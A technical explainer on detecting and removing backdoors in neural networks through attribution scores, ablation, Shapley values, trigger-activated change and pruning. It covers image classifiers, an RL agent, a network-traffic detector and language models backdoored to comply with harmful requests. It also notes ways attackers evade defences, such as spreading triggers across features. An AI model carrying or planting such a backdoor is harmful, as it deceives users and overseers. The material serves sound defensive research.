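Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, looked for the pixels responsible for a classifier's decision. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer. It then divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the pixels.

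Let neuron i feed into neuron j in the next layer through the weight w_ij. It adds z_ij = a_i w_ij to the pre-activation of j, which is z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j, where b_j is a bias. If R_j is the relevance of j, then the relevance of i is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) R_j.

Each neuron passes its relevance back to the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its pre-activation. On the triggered photograph, the third neuron has a relevance of 12.0 and a pre-activation of 4.0. Suppose a neuron that detects one corner of the patch contributes 3.5 of the 4.0, and a neuron that detects edges contributes the other 0.5. The corner detector gets 3.5/4.0 of the relevance, which is 10.5, and the edge detector gets the remaining 1.5.

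The two parts add up to 12.0 again. If this holds for every neuron, the total relevance is the same in each layer and equals the logit, a property that Bach and colleagues call conservation. A nonzero bias breaks conservation because the inputs of j receive R_j(1 − b_j/z_j) in total instead of R_j. If the edge detector supplied 1.5 and the third neuron had a bias of −1, the pre-activation would still be 4.0, but the two detectors would receive 10.5 and 4.5, a total of 15.0 instead of 12.0. A common variant, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to the magnitude of z_j so that the fraction does not become very large when z_j is near zero. This also reduces the relevance passed to the inputs.

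Conservation alone does not determine the correct scores. As a counterexample, Bach and colleagues give a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. On the clean photograph, this rule would give the second neuron 0.6/2.8 of the logit of 1.6, or +0.34, although that neuron lowers the logit by 0.6. The four scores would still add up to 1.6. Another of their rules weights positive and negative contributions separately, using adjustable factors. With factors of 2 and −1, the fourth neuron's score is 2.2 instead of 1.5, and the second neuron's is −1.6 instead of −0.6. An LRP score therefore means little unless the analyst also states the rule.

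In a network whose only nonlinear function is ReLU, ε-LRP gives the same result as gradient times activation when ε is negligible, so an analyst who has computed one learns nothing from the other. In the example, the corner detector might have an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.7 to the third neuron, which has a weight of 3.0 on the logit. The gradient is 0.7 × 3.0 = 2.1, and multiplying it by 5 gives 10.5, the same as LRP. Ancona and colleagues proved the equivalence by showing that LRP replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with the ratio of its output to its input. For ReLU, both are 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative. For the sigmoid function, which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, the slope at an input of 0.01 is 0.25 but the ratio is about 50. The researchers found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful results with such functions. *Understanding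 and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) confirms the equivalence for ReLU by a different argument.

#### Comparing neurons across layers

The total relevance is the same in every layer, so neurons in wider layers have less relevance on average. If the logit is 13.3, the average is 0.21 in a layer of 64 neurons and 0.026 in a layer of 512. A relevance of 0.2 would therefore be ordinary in the smaller layer but nearly eight times the average in the larger one. A single cut-off for the whole network would flag mostly neurons in narrow layers, so each neuron has to be compared with others in its own layer.

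Percentages can mislead even within a layer, because contributions can be positive or negative. On the clean photograph, the fourth neuron accounts for 94% of the logit and the second for −38%. If the positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled out, the percentages would be huge.

Scores from different layers also overlap. The corner detector's 10.5 is part of the third neuron's 12.0, so adding them would count the same evidence twice. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which studies language models, blocks the gradient from flowing through later feed-forward layers when it scores a neuron. This removes the double counting but undervalues neurons that work through those layers. The paper concludes that neither blocking the gradient nor letting it flow is clearly unbiased. If a backdoor first detects a patch and then passes the signal on, blocking the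 gradient could hide the detector.

### Integrated gradients and conductance

The gradient at a single point can miss a neuron whose effect has levelled off. Integrated gradients deals with this by moving gradually from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x, and averaging the gradient along the way. The attribution of pixel i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂s_c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,

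where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. Dhamdhere and colleagues extended the method to hidden neurons by counting only the part of the attribution that passes through the neuron. They call this the neuron's conductance. Their formula sums over all pixels, but Shrikumar and colleagues showed that it simplifies to

Cond_j = ∫₀¹ (∂s_c/∂a_j) (da_j/dα) dα.

In practice, the analyst moves from x′ to x in small steps, multiplies the neuron's gradient at each step by the change in its activation since the last step, and adds up the products. In the example where the output levelled off at 1, the gradient is 1 while the activation rises from 0 to 1 and 0 while it rises from 1 to 2, so the conductance is 1. In the example where the output began to rise late, the conductance is 0.1. Both values equal the actual change in the output.

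The conductances in a layer add up to s_c(x) − s_c(x′), so each one is relative to the baseline. If the baseline were a black image that left all four neurons in the first example at zero, the fourth would have a conductance of 1.5 on the clean photograph. An analyst who has the triggered photograph and its clean original could instead use the original as the baseline. The conductances would then add up to 13.3 − 1.6 = 11.7, and the third neuron would account for all of it, because only its activation differs between the two photographs.

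Conductance takes longer to compute because the network has to process every step. In a test by Shrikumar and colleagues on a network that classifies handwritten digits, conductance took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100, while multiplying a single gradient by the change in activation took about 14 seconds. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) therefore uses gradient times activation to score every neuron in language models with 4 to 20 billion parameters.

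### Ablation, redundancy and the Shapley value

Ablation measures the effect of removing a neuron directly. For a logit, the score is

s_c(x) − s_c(x with a_j = 0).

In the last hidden layer, a neuron's contribution to a logit is its activation times its weight, because the logit is a weighted sum. Ancona and colleagues show that ablation, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and a related method, DeepLIFT, all give the same result if the model is linear and the baseline is zero.

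Zheng and colleagues define a backdoor neuron by the effect of its ablation on the loss. They add the trigger to images, keep the true labels and calculate the average cross-entropy, which they call the backdoor loss. It is high when the backdoor works, because the network then gives the wrong answer with confidence. The sensitivity of neuron k in layer l is

α(l, k) = L_bd(F) − L_bd(F without neuron k of layer l),

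where F is the network and L_bd is its backdoor loss. A backdoor neuron is one whose sensitivity exceeds a chosen threshold. For the patched dog, the loss is −log 0.047, or about 3.05. Without the neuron that detects the patch, it is −log 0.936, or about 0.07, so the neuron's sensitivity is 2.98. The definition needs triggered images, so it is mainly useful to researchers who planted the backdoor themselves.

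A neuron's score depends on the value that replaces its activation. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) replaces a filter's output with its mean over a set of validation images, which keeps the average signal from the layer intact. If the fourth neuron has an activation of 3.0 on every clean image, replacing that activation with its mean changes nothing, so the neuron's score is zero. Using zero instead gives a score of 1.5. If the third neuron's clean mean is 0.1, its score on the triggered photograph is 11.7 with the mean as the replacement and 12.0 with zero. Using the mean therefore separates a neuron that is always on from one that responds to the trigger.

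#### Two neurons that can each do the job

Ablating one neuron at a time fails when the backdoor uses redundant neurons. Suppose the patch activates two neurons, and each adds 6 to the "tabby cat" logit of the dog photograph. The logit is 13 with both neurons, 7 with either one and 1 with neither, while the "dog" logit stays at 4. The network therefore predicts "tabby cat" unless both neurons are removed. If the score is 1 for "tabby cat" and 0 for any other answer, removing either neuron alone leaves the score at 1, so each appears to contribute nothing even though the two together make up the whole backdoor.

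The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, considers every group of neurons that a given neuron could join. If N is the set of all n neurons and V(S) is the network's score when only the neurons in S are working, the Shapley value of neuron i is

φ_i = (1/n) Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of the same size that leave out neuron i. This is also the average amount by which the score rises when neuron i joins, if the neurons join one by one in random order. In the example, whichever of the two neurons joins first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each neuron comes first half the time, so both have a Shapley value of ½. If there were ten such neurons, each would have a value of one tenth.

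Suppose instead that each neuron adds only 2. The "tabby cat" logit is then 5 with both neurons and 3 with one, so it beats "dog" only with both. Removing either neuron breaks the backdoor, and single ablation gives each a score of 1. The Shapley value is still ½ for each, so an analyst can see from it that both neurons matter, but not whether removing one is enough to break the backdoor. Single ablation does distinguish the two cases, but its scores add up to 0 in the first and 2 in the second, while the backdoor is worth 1 in both.

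The measures disagree partly because they score the final answer. If they scored the "tabby cat" logit instead, each neuron in the first case would contribute 6 by both single ablation and Shapley value, because the logit is the sum of what the neurons add. The neurons are redundant for the final answer because the network picks the highest logit, no matter how large its lead. In a deep network, though, a later ReLU neuron or a saturated unit can create the same redundancy before the signal reaches any logit.

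Ancona and colleagues proved a more general limit on the methods they compared. Unless the network behaves linearly, none of them assigns scores whose sum correctly predicts the effect of removing every possible group of features. The scores can't account for interactions between neurons because each neuron gets only one number.

Computing an exact Shapley value requires testing every subset of filters, which is impossible for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, the image network Ghorbani and Zou studied. Instead, they sampled random orderings of the filters, skipped the stages where too few filters were working for the network to function, and focused on filters that might be in the top 100. In a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this focus cut the number of samples about tenfold. Removing the top 10 filters from Inception-v3 lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20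 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect. Their method works with any score, so an analyst with triggered images could use the attack success rate.

On a clean input, though, the Shapley value can miss a dormant backdoor neuron, just as gradient times activation can. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) proves that a neuron with an activation of zero has a Shapley value of zero within its layer if the baseline is also zero. Detecting a dormant backdoor neuron therefore requires either a triggered input or a measure that leaves out the activation, such as the gradient. Sikka, Sur and colleagues take the second approach in the theoretical argument of *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020), where the attributions are the weights of the last layer. They also look at classes the network did not predict.

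### Do the scores match what ablation finds?

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four measures on GoogleNet, an image network. For each of 100 images, they took the ten highest-scoring filters and measured how much the logit fell when they ablated each one separately. In another test, they used each measure to select a few filters and trained a small classifier on them to distinguish five kinds of object. Internal influence, one of the measures, averages the gradient along the same path as conductance but does not multiply it by the change in activation.

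| Measure | Correlation with ablation | Classifier accuracy, 5 filters | Classifier accuracy, 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

How strongly a filter activated was almost no guide to how much the prediction depended on it. Gradient times activation agreed best with the ablation results, but Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that the test is biased towards it, because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. Conductance was better at selecting useful filters. The network's prediction changed after they removed an average of 3.7 filters with high conductance.

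The effect of removing many neurons at once is harder to predict. In the digit network, Shrikumar and colleagues ablated the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from those on a black image, then compared the change in the output with the sum of the scores. Conductance and the single-gradient method had nearly the same average error in both layers tested. The simpler version of DeepLIFT, which replaces the gradient of each nonlinear function with its average slope between the baseline and the input, was about as accurate as both. DeepLIFT's default settings, which use a different rule in the fully connected layers, were more accurate, with 43% less error than conductance in the second layer. Shrikumar and colleagues advise against expecting the single-gradient method to do as well elsewhere, since it misses effects that have levelled off.

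More recent tests mostly use transformers, where the output is usually the score of a possible next word, and a single gradient can fail completely to estimate a component's contribution. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared gradient-based estimates with the effects measured by activation patching, which replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another and reruns the network. They used 100 pairs of sentences in which a model has to work out who received an object. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the estimates and the measured effects was 0.006. Replacing the gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) rules designed for transformers raised it to 0.956. These rules treat some parts of the calculation, such as attention weights, as constants. However, the study added up the scores across each component,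 so the figures describe whole layer outputs and not individual neurons.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested the same rules on individual neurons. The rules outperformed integrated gradients in almost every setting, and about 200 neurons were enough to account almost perfectly for the model's behaviour on the task. Activation alone remains unreliable. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) grouped neurons by different scores and used ablation to test whether the groups controlled particular behaviours. All three scores based only on activation did slightly worse than a baseline that shuffled the neurons between groups, while every score that used a gradient did much better.

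A score can also get the direction of an effect wrong. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) studied features that a second network had learned to extract from a language model's activations. Gradient-based estimates correctly predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the output far more often than did scores from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. So a neuron may have little effect on the network's answer even if it separates triggered inputs from clean ones very well.

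Gradient-based estimates that are accurate for one network can be wrong for another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared these estimates with activation patching in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation between the two methods was 0.946. In π0.5, changing the direction in an instruction had the largest positive estimated effect of all the changes tested, but its measured effect was negative.

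Integrated gradients takes more computation than a method based on a single gradient, but it isn't always more reliable. *FlyHack* (2026) tested all 604 connections one at a time in small models of a fly's visual system. For each of two behaviours in ten models, it identified the 20 connections with the largest measured effects, or 400 in total. Integrated gradients left 127 of these out of its top 40 for the relevant model and behaviour, while the single-gradient method left out 72. Both methods agreed better with the measurements when their baseline matched the replacement value used in the experiment, so an analyst who plans to ablate neurons to their clean means should compute the scores relative to those means.

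None of these comparisons used a backdoored network. A backdoor may be easier to score than an ordinary behaviour if one neuron causes most of its effect, as in the four-neuron example, or harder if backup neurons can produce the same effect. To allow for both possibilities, an analyst can use a gradient-based score to draw up a longer list of neurons than necessary, then ablate them singly and in groups.

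## Comparing neurons on inputs with and without the trigger

An analyst who can reproduce the trigger can measure each neuron's trigger-activated change directly. They run every clean input through the network with and without the trigger and rank the neurons by their average change. They then repeat the procedure on a clean model to see how large the changes are without a backdoor.

### The trigger-activated change

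Using the same input for both versions matters because a photograph's content usually affects a neuron far more than a small patch does. Suppose a neuron's activation varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 4, and the patch raises it by about 2. If the analyst compares ten clean photographs with ten different triggered ones, the difference of 2 has a standard error of about 1.8 and could easily be due to chance. If they use the same ten photographs with and without the patch, and the rise varies with a standard deviation of only 0.5, the standard error is 0.16. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) also pair inputs to language models, because the prompt itself can confound a direct comparison of triggered inputs.

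When the analyst has triggered examples but can't separate the trigger from the image, the next best option is to compare them with clean images of the same kind of object. In a poisoned training set, this means matching images by what they show, whatever their labels. A picture of a dog with the trigger patch and the label "tabby cat" differs from a clean picture of a tabby cat in both the patch and the animal, so the analyst should compare it with clean pictures of dogs.

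Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced the trigger-activated change, or TAC, to measure how much a trigger affects each channel. For channel k, it is

TAC_k = (1/|D|) Σ_{x ∈ D} ‖F_k(x) − F_k(τ(x))‖₂

where D is a set of test images, τ(x) is image x with the trigger added, F_k is the channel's grid of pre-activations, and the double bars stand for the L2 norm. Iwahana and colleagues use a simpler version for a single neuron, the average of a_j(τ(x)) − a_j(x), which keeps the sign of the change.

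The two versions can rank neurons differently. If the trigger raises a neuron's activation by 2 on half the images and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the signed average is 0, while the average absolute change is 2. Only the signed version shows whether the trigger switches a neuron on or off. The norm is the same for a rise of 1 at all 64 positions of a grid as for a rise of 8 at a single position. Because it uses pre-activations, it is large for a channel that moves from −20 to −5 everywhere, even though the channel's output after ReLU is still zero.

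Zheng and colleagues measured how much each channel's activation changed when the trigger was added to the input, using a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the rest, and they treated these as potential backdoor channels. They point out that defenders generally can't measure this change because they don't have the trigger. Later methods try to estimate the change from clean data.

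A large change in a neuron's activation doesn't necessarily affect the prediction. In the last hidden layer, the trigger changes a logit by the sum of each neuron's change times its weight on that logit. The third neuron in the earlier four-neuron example added 11.7 to the target logit, but with a weight of zero the same rise would have added nothing. An analyst can therefore multiply each neuron's signed change by its weight to find the neurons that push the network towards the target class.

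Neurons in earlier layers have no single weight to multiply by, and neurons in later layers may change only because the network is now computing a different answer. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* shows how hard this is to rule out. The researchers studied language models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests, and averaged the change in activations over 50 prompts. In the middle and later layers, the changes pointed in similar directions even for triggers as different as an inserted word and a literary style, with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The backdoors may share a mechanism, but the researchers note that similar outputs may also have contributed. In an image classifier, the analyst can check whether a flagged neuron is just as active on real members of the target class. If so, the neuron may represent the class, such as "tabby cat",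 rather than the trigger patch.

### The same comparison in a clean model

A trigger changes the input pixels, so it will change some activations even in a network without a backdoor. A clean model with the same architecture, given the same triggered images, shows how much change to expect. The analyst has to compare the range of changes in the two models rather than individual neurons, because neurons in the same position may respond to different features in separately trained networks.

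*UNIT* ran this control with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Poisoned images produced much higher activations than clean ones in the most important neurons of the backdoored models, but not in those of the clean model. The backdoored models covered eleven attacks, whose triggers included patches, reflections, photo filters and slight warping. The clean model had no trigger of its own, so the researchers used the BadNets patch as a dummy trigger.

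In this control, the researchers selected neurons in the clean model the same way, by their importance on poisoned images, which rules out that this selection alone creates the gap. But the control used only a patch trigger. A photo filter changes every pixel and might shift activations in a clean model too, so the result is weaker evidence for attacks that alter the whole image.

Examining individual neurons can reveal differences between clean and poisoned images that are not visible in the layer as a whole. Some recent attacks, such as Adap-Blend, make the two kinds of image look alike at the layer level, but *UNIT* still found a gap in the selected neurons.

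A simple cut-off does not always separate the activations caused by a trigger from ordinary ones. *UNIT* capped every neuron's activation at a fixed number of standard deviations above its mean on clean inputs, in a backdoored network with 92% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of almost 100%. A cap at 3.5 standard deviations reduced the success rate to 20% and clean accuracy to 90%. A cap at 1.5 reduced the success rate to 4%, but clean accuracy fell to 40% because ordinary features also produce activations above that level.

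The proposed defence instead gives each neuron its own cap. The caps start at four standard deviations above the clean mean, and gradient descent then adjusts them, with a target of losing no more than two percentage points of accuracy on held-out clean images. In the same network, this reduced the success rate to 4% and kept accuracy at 91.6%. Over 14 attacks, the average success rate fell from 98.4% to 3.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 91.8%. The Adap-Blend attack still succeeded 15% of the time. The defence needs only clean images, but the results support the comparison with triggered images because capping unusually high activations removes most of the backdoor's effect.

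*Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* found that a trigger shifts the activations of a backdoored ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 but hardly affects those of a clean one. The paper also examines the effect of reversing this shift.

It answers this mathematically for a small network with batch normalisation, where neuron j has the activation

a_j(x) = γ_j (w_j · x − m_j) / √v_j + β_j.

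Here m_j and v_j are the stored mean and variance, w_j holds the neuron's weights, and γ_j and β_j are learned constants. If the trigger adds ε to the average input and leaves the spread unchanged, it adds w_j · ε to the term w_j · x. Replacing m_j with m_j + w_j · ε cancels this exactly, so the neuron has the same activation on a triggered input as it would without the trigger.

The paper proves that reversing more of the shift makes the network assign more triggered inputs to their true class. The proof covers two classes with bell-shaped input distributions and a network with one hidden layer. It assumes that the network is wrong on less than half of each class, that the attack succeeds more than half the time, and that the trigger doesn't increase the spread of the inputs. In this setting, the shift accounts for the wrong answer, and reversing it changes none of the trained weights. But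 the reversal is applied to every neuron in the layer at once, so it doesn't show which neurons the backdoor depends on.

### A harmless event as the control

An analyst who has no clean model that matches the suspect one can instead compare the trigger with another event the same network should react to. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) did this in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to choose actions that earn rewards.

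The agent has to cross a small grid to reach a goal square without stepping into lava. In each episode, a river of lava, a safe passage through it and three extra lava squares appear in random places. When the extra squares line up with the river to form a cross, the backdoored agent walks into the lava. Each part of this trigger is ordinary scenery, so a filter for unusual objects might miss it. In the game Breakout, Vyas and colleagues found that an existing defence removed a white square in the corner of the screen but not a trigger that looked like a missing brick.

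Researchers trained one clean agent and one backdoored agent, and both were about 95% accurate on 1,000 episodes without the trigger. They examined the 256 neurons of the actor, the part of the network that chooses actions, collecting 3,219 samples from 1,000 episodes with the trigger and 3,682 samples from 1,000 episodes in which the goal was visible. Several neurons responded much more strongly to the trigger than to the goal, while others responded about equally to both.

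The goal is a better control than an empty floor because, like the trigger, it is something the agent needs to notice and act on. The made-up activation frequencies below show the difference.

| What the neuron detects | Empty floor | Goal in view | Trigger in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything important | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| The goal | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| The lava cross | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The trigger strongly activates both the first and third neurons compared with an empty floor, but it raises only the third neuron's activation frequency compared with the goal. The comparison with the goal is especially important here because the attacker rewarded the agent for responding to the trigger much as the environment rewarded it for reaching the goal, so a neuron that signals an approaching reward would respond to both.

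However, the backdoor might depend on that reward neuron, and comparing the trigger with the goal would then hide the neuron's role. The goal also differs from the trigger in ways unrelated to the backdoor, such as not being made of lava. A closer control would be a view of the same three lava squares when they don't line up with the river. Several controls would help the analyst work out which part of the scene a neuron responds to.

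Vyas and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney U-test to check whether each neuron's values tend to be higher in one group than in the other. With 256 neurons and a significance level of 5%, about 13 would pass by chance even if the trigger and the goal had identical effects. Samples from the same episode also resemble one another, so they provide less independent evidence than the sample sizes suggest. And with thousands of samples, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Some of the neurons that passed had nearly the same distribution in both groups, so it is better to rank them by the size of the difference than by the test result.

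They also built a detector from the activations of 64 neurons in 10,000 episodes without the trigger. It sets a normal range for each neuron and flags an episode if the number of activations outside their ranges exceeds a cut-off. The best version used ranges from the 2nd to the 98th percentile and flagged 92% of triggered episodes and 3% of clean ones. The researchers chose it after trying nine kinds of range with 80 cut-offs each, so it may do somewhat worse on new episodes. A defender could set the ranges with clean episodes alone, but would need triggered ones to find the best cut-off this way.

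### Active paths in an intrusion detector

Høyheim and colleagues studied a harder case, in which some examples in the data contain the trigger but nobody has marked which ones. Their neural network classifies summaries of network traffic as benign or malicious. Each summary has 121 features, and the neural network has three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights.

The trigger uses the time-to-live value, a counter in each packet that limits how many routers the packet can pass through. A record stores the highest and lowest values among its packets. The highest value was always between 62 and 64 in the original data, so the researchers used a highest value of 66 as the trigger. They added it to 1% of the records, spread equally over benign and malicious traffic, and relabelled the malicious ones as benign. In a second experiment, the trigger also set the lowest value to 61. A real attacker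 could produce either trigger by changing the packets they send.

#### Exact contributions of the features

For any one record, a ReLU network is a linear function of its inputs, because each neuron either passes its value on or outputs zero. Take a network with two features and two hidden neurons, whose pre-activations are 2x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + x₂. The output is three times the first neuron's activation plus the second's. For the record (2, 1), the pre-activations are 3 and −1, so only the first neuron is active and the output is

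3(2x₁ − x₂) = 6x₁ − 3x₂ = 9.

The first feature contributes 12 and the second −3. For the record (1, 3), only the second neuron is active. The output is −x₁ + x₂ = 2, so the first feature contributes −1 and the second 3.

Each feature's contribution is its value times the gradient. The contributions add up to the output's pre-activation, except for a constant if the neurons have biases. The gradients hold only for the record they were computed on.

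#### Finding the trigger by clustering

Høyheim and colleagues expected the trigger features to contribute similarly to every triggered record, while the contributions of other features would vary. They therefore computed the contributions for all records that the network classified as benign, reduced them to a few dimensions and clustered them with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups and can leave outliers unassigned. They treated the largest cluster as normal and calculated the squared difference between each feature's average contribution in that cluster and in the other cluster.

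In both experiments the algorithm found two main clusters, which differed most in the trigger features. With one trigger feature, the smaller cluster contained 3,233 records, all with a maximum time-to-live of 66. Only three records with that value were in the larger cluster. With two trigger features, the smaller cluster contained 3,143 triggered records, but another 430, or 12% of the triggered records, were grouped with the normal records.

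The differences in contribution were also smaller with two features, and Høyheim and colleagues suggest that the method may be less robust when a trigger uses several. An attacker could exploit this by spreading the trigger over many features, so that each contributes only a little. Triggered records made up about 8% of the two clusters, although the researchers had planted the trigger in only 1% of the data, so the clustering task may have been easier than it would be with 1% triggered records.

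#### Counting paths and removing weights

The next step is to find the weights through which the trigger works. For each record, the algorithm identifies the active neurons and the weights that connect to them. It counts how often each complete pattern of weights occurs in a cluster and keeps the patterns that occur more than 50 times. The researchers use this threshold because without it, both clusters might appear to use all the paths. They then set to zero the weights that neither cluster uses, and the weights from the trigger features to the first hidden layer that belong to the triggered cluster's common patterns. The network needs no retraining.

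Counting patterns differs from counting how often a neuron activates, because a neuron could be active on every triggered record and still be missed if the other neurons formed a different pattern each time. The fixed threshold is also stricter for the triggered cluster. In the first experiment, the threshold of 50 records is 1.5% of the triggered cluster but only 0.13% of the normal one.

The table gives the accuracy before and after removing the weights.

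| Trigger features | Traffic | Clean, before | Triggered, before | Clean, after | Triggered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Benign | 99.48% | 99.98% | 99.50% | 98.90% |
| One | Malicious | 91.34% | 5.19% | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| Two | Benign | 99.57% | 99.99% | 99.71% | 99.96% |
| Two | Malicious | 90.91% | 0.00% | 90.91% | 90.48% |

Removing the weights made the network almost as accurate on triggered malicious traffic as on clean malicious traffic. Adding the one-feature trigger to the test data had lowered overall accuracy only from 99.29% to 97.79%, so that measure would barely have revealed the problem. Malicious traffic is rare, and the network could miss nearly all of it and still be right most of the time. Small differences between the accuracy figures for malicious traffic may not mean much, because the figures are all consistent with a test sample of 231 malicious records,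 in which 90.48% and 90.91% would differ by one record.

Both experiments use the same dataset of simulated attacks on a small company, and the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. They haven't compared their method with other defences on this data. A simple comparison would be to replace every time-to-live value with a constant, which would also disable the trigger. The method requires a network with piecewise linear functions such as ReLU, and removing weights works only if the triggered records use recognisably different paths.

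The largest cluster serves as the baseline, so the analyst doesn't need a separate set of trusted clean data. But they do need enough triggered records to form a separate cluster, so someone who has downloaded a public model without its training data can't use the method. They also need to know the subject well, because the method doesn't distinguish a backdoor from a learned correlation. An expert in network traffic would be suspicious of a detector that classifies any record with a time-to-live of 66 as benign, but would find it harder to judge a feature that often does separate benign traffic from attacks.

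## Testing whether a flagged neuron causes the behaviour

A neuron with a high activation frequency, contribution score or trigger-activated change is only a candidate for involvement in a backdoor. To find out whether the backdoor depends on it, the analyst has to change its activation and measure the effect on the output.

Removing a neuron's activity on triggered inputs (ablation) tests whether the backdoor needs the neuron, while raising its activity on clean inputs (stimulation) tests whether the neuron is enough to produce the target class. The two tests can give different results. For example, ablating either of the two redundant neurons described earlier changes nothing, but stimulating either one would make the network label a clean image of a dog "tabby cat".

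### Removing neurons in rank order

The analyst ranks the neurons using one set of images and tests the effect of ablating them on another, so that quirks of the first set don't make the ranking look better than it is. They remove the highest-ranked neuron, then the top two, the top five and so on. After each step they measure the attack success rate on triggered images and the accuracy on clean ones, and plot both against the number of neurons removed. If the highest-ranked neurons carry the backdoor, the attack success rate falls early while clean accuracy stays nearly level. If both fall together, the ablation may just be damaging the network in general.

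The analyst should compare the curves with those for random groups of neurons from the same layer. Suppose that removing 20 flagged neurons cuts the attack success rate from 99% to 5%. If the rate stays near 99% when each of several random groups of 20 is removed instead, the drop depends on which neurons are removed. If it falls to 10%, removing any 20 neurons from the layer has a similar effect, and the result is only weak evidence that the flagged ones cause the behaviour.

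Randomly chosen neurons can be too weak a control, because many neurons in a layer may be dormant and ablating those has no effect. A stricter control pairs each flagged neuron with an unflagged one that has about the same average activation on triggered images. Ablating either group then removes about the same amount of activity, so a difference in the effect must come from how that activity influences the network's output.

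### Pruning by activation gap

After reconstructing a trigger, Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by the gap between their activations on clean images and on images with that trigger. They then pruned neurons, starting with the largest gap, until the network no longer responded to the reconstructed trigger.

In the traffic-sign network, pruning 30% of the layer cut the attack success rate to nearly zero and reduced clean accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. The digit network and one of the face networks gave similar results after the researchers pruned 10 to 30%. In the other face network, accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 81.4% by the time the attack success rate was down to 1.6%. That network's second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, and the researchers concluded that the backdoor and the ordinary task were heavily mixed there. When they pruned the last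 convolutional layer instead, the attack success rate fell below 1% in all four networks, accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points, and they had to remove at most 8% of the neurons. An analyst who tests only one layer could therefore wrongly conclude that a backdoor can't be separated from the ordinary task.

Wang and colleagues also did the opposite experiment, keeping the top 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer and setting the other 99% to zero. The attack still worked. So 1% of the neurons were enough to trigger the backdoor, but disabling it required ablating close to 30%. They attribute the difference to redundancy, since lower-ranked neurons can still trigger the backdoor after the top ones are removed. An analyst who ablated only the top 1% might have wrongly ruled out the neurons that carried most of the signal.

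However, the experiment with the top 1% is less demanding than it sounds, because it sets the other 99% of the layer to zero. This removes most of the evidence for the image's true class, which the backdoor has to outweigh in an intact network, so even weak evidence for the target class may be enough. Stimulating the same neurons while the rest of the layer keeps its normal activations would be a harder test.

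Pruning with a reconstructed trigger can also fail without the analyst noticing. Wang and colleagues tested a face recogniser with 2,622 classes, whose attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons. After the researchers pruned 30% of the layer, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the original still worked on 87.3%. An analyst without the original trigger would have seen only the lower figure. The two triggers had affected the network differently even before pruning. Among the top 1% of neurons, the average activation was 2.14 on clean images, 8.10 with the reconstructed trigger and 17.11 with the original.

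### Sensitivity to changes in the weights

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), a defence from 2021, requires only the network and some clean inputs, not the trigger. It changes the weights of neurons in the way that most increases the network's misclassifications. Wu and colleagues report that backdoor neurons are more sensitive to such changes than other neurons, so ANP prunes the most sensitive ones.

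The earlier dog photograph shows why this test might work. The logits were 4 for "dog" and 1 for "tabby cat", and the neuron that detects the patch had a weight of 2 on the "tabby cat" logit. Suppose its pre-activation on the clean photograph is −0.1, so it is off. If changing its incoming weights raised its pre-activation to 2, it would add 4 to the "tabby cat" logit, bringing it to 5, and the network would misclassify the photograph. The same rise in a neuron with a weight of 0.2 would add only 0.4. But if the patch detector's pre-activation were −20, a modest change to its weights would leave it off, and the test could miss it.

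ANP ranks neurons by how much they could affect the output, and the trigger-activated change ranks them by how much the trigger affects them, so the two rankings can differ. For example, a neuron that the network needs for recognising ordinary objects might rank high under ANP even if the trigger hardly affects it.

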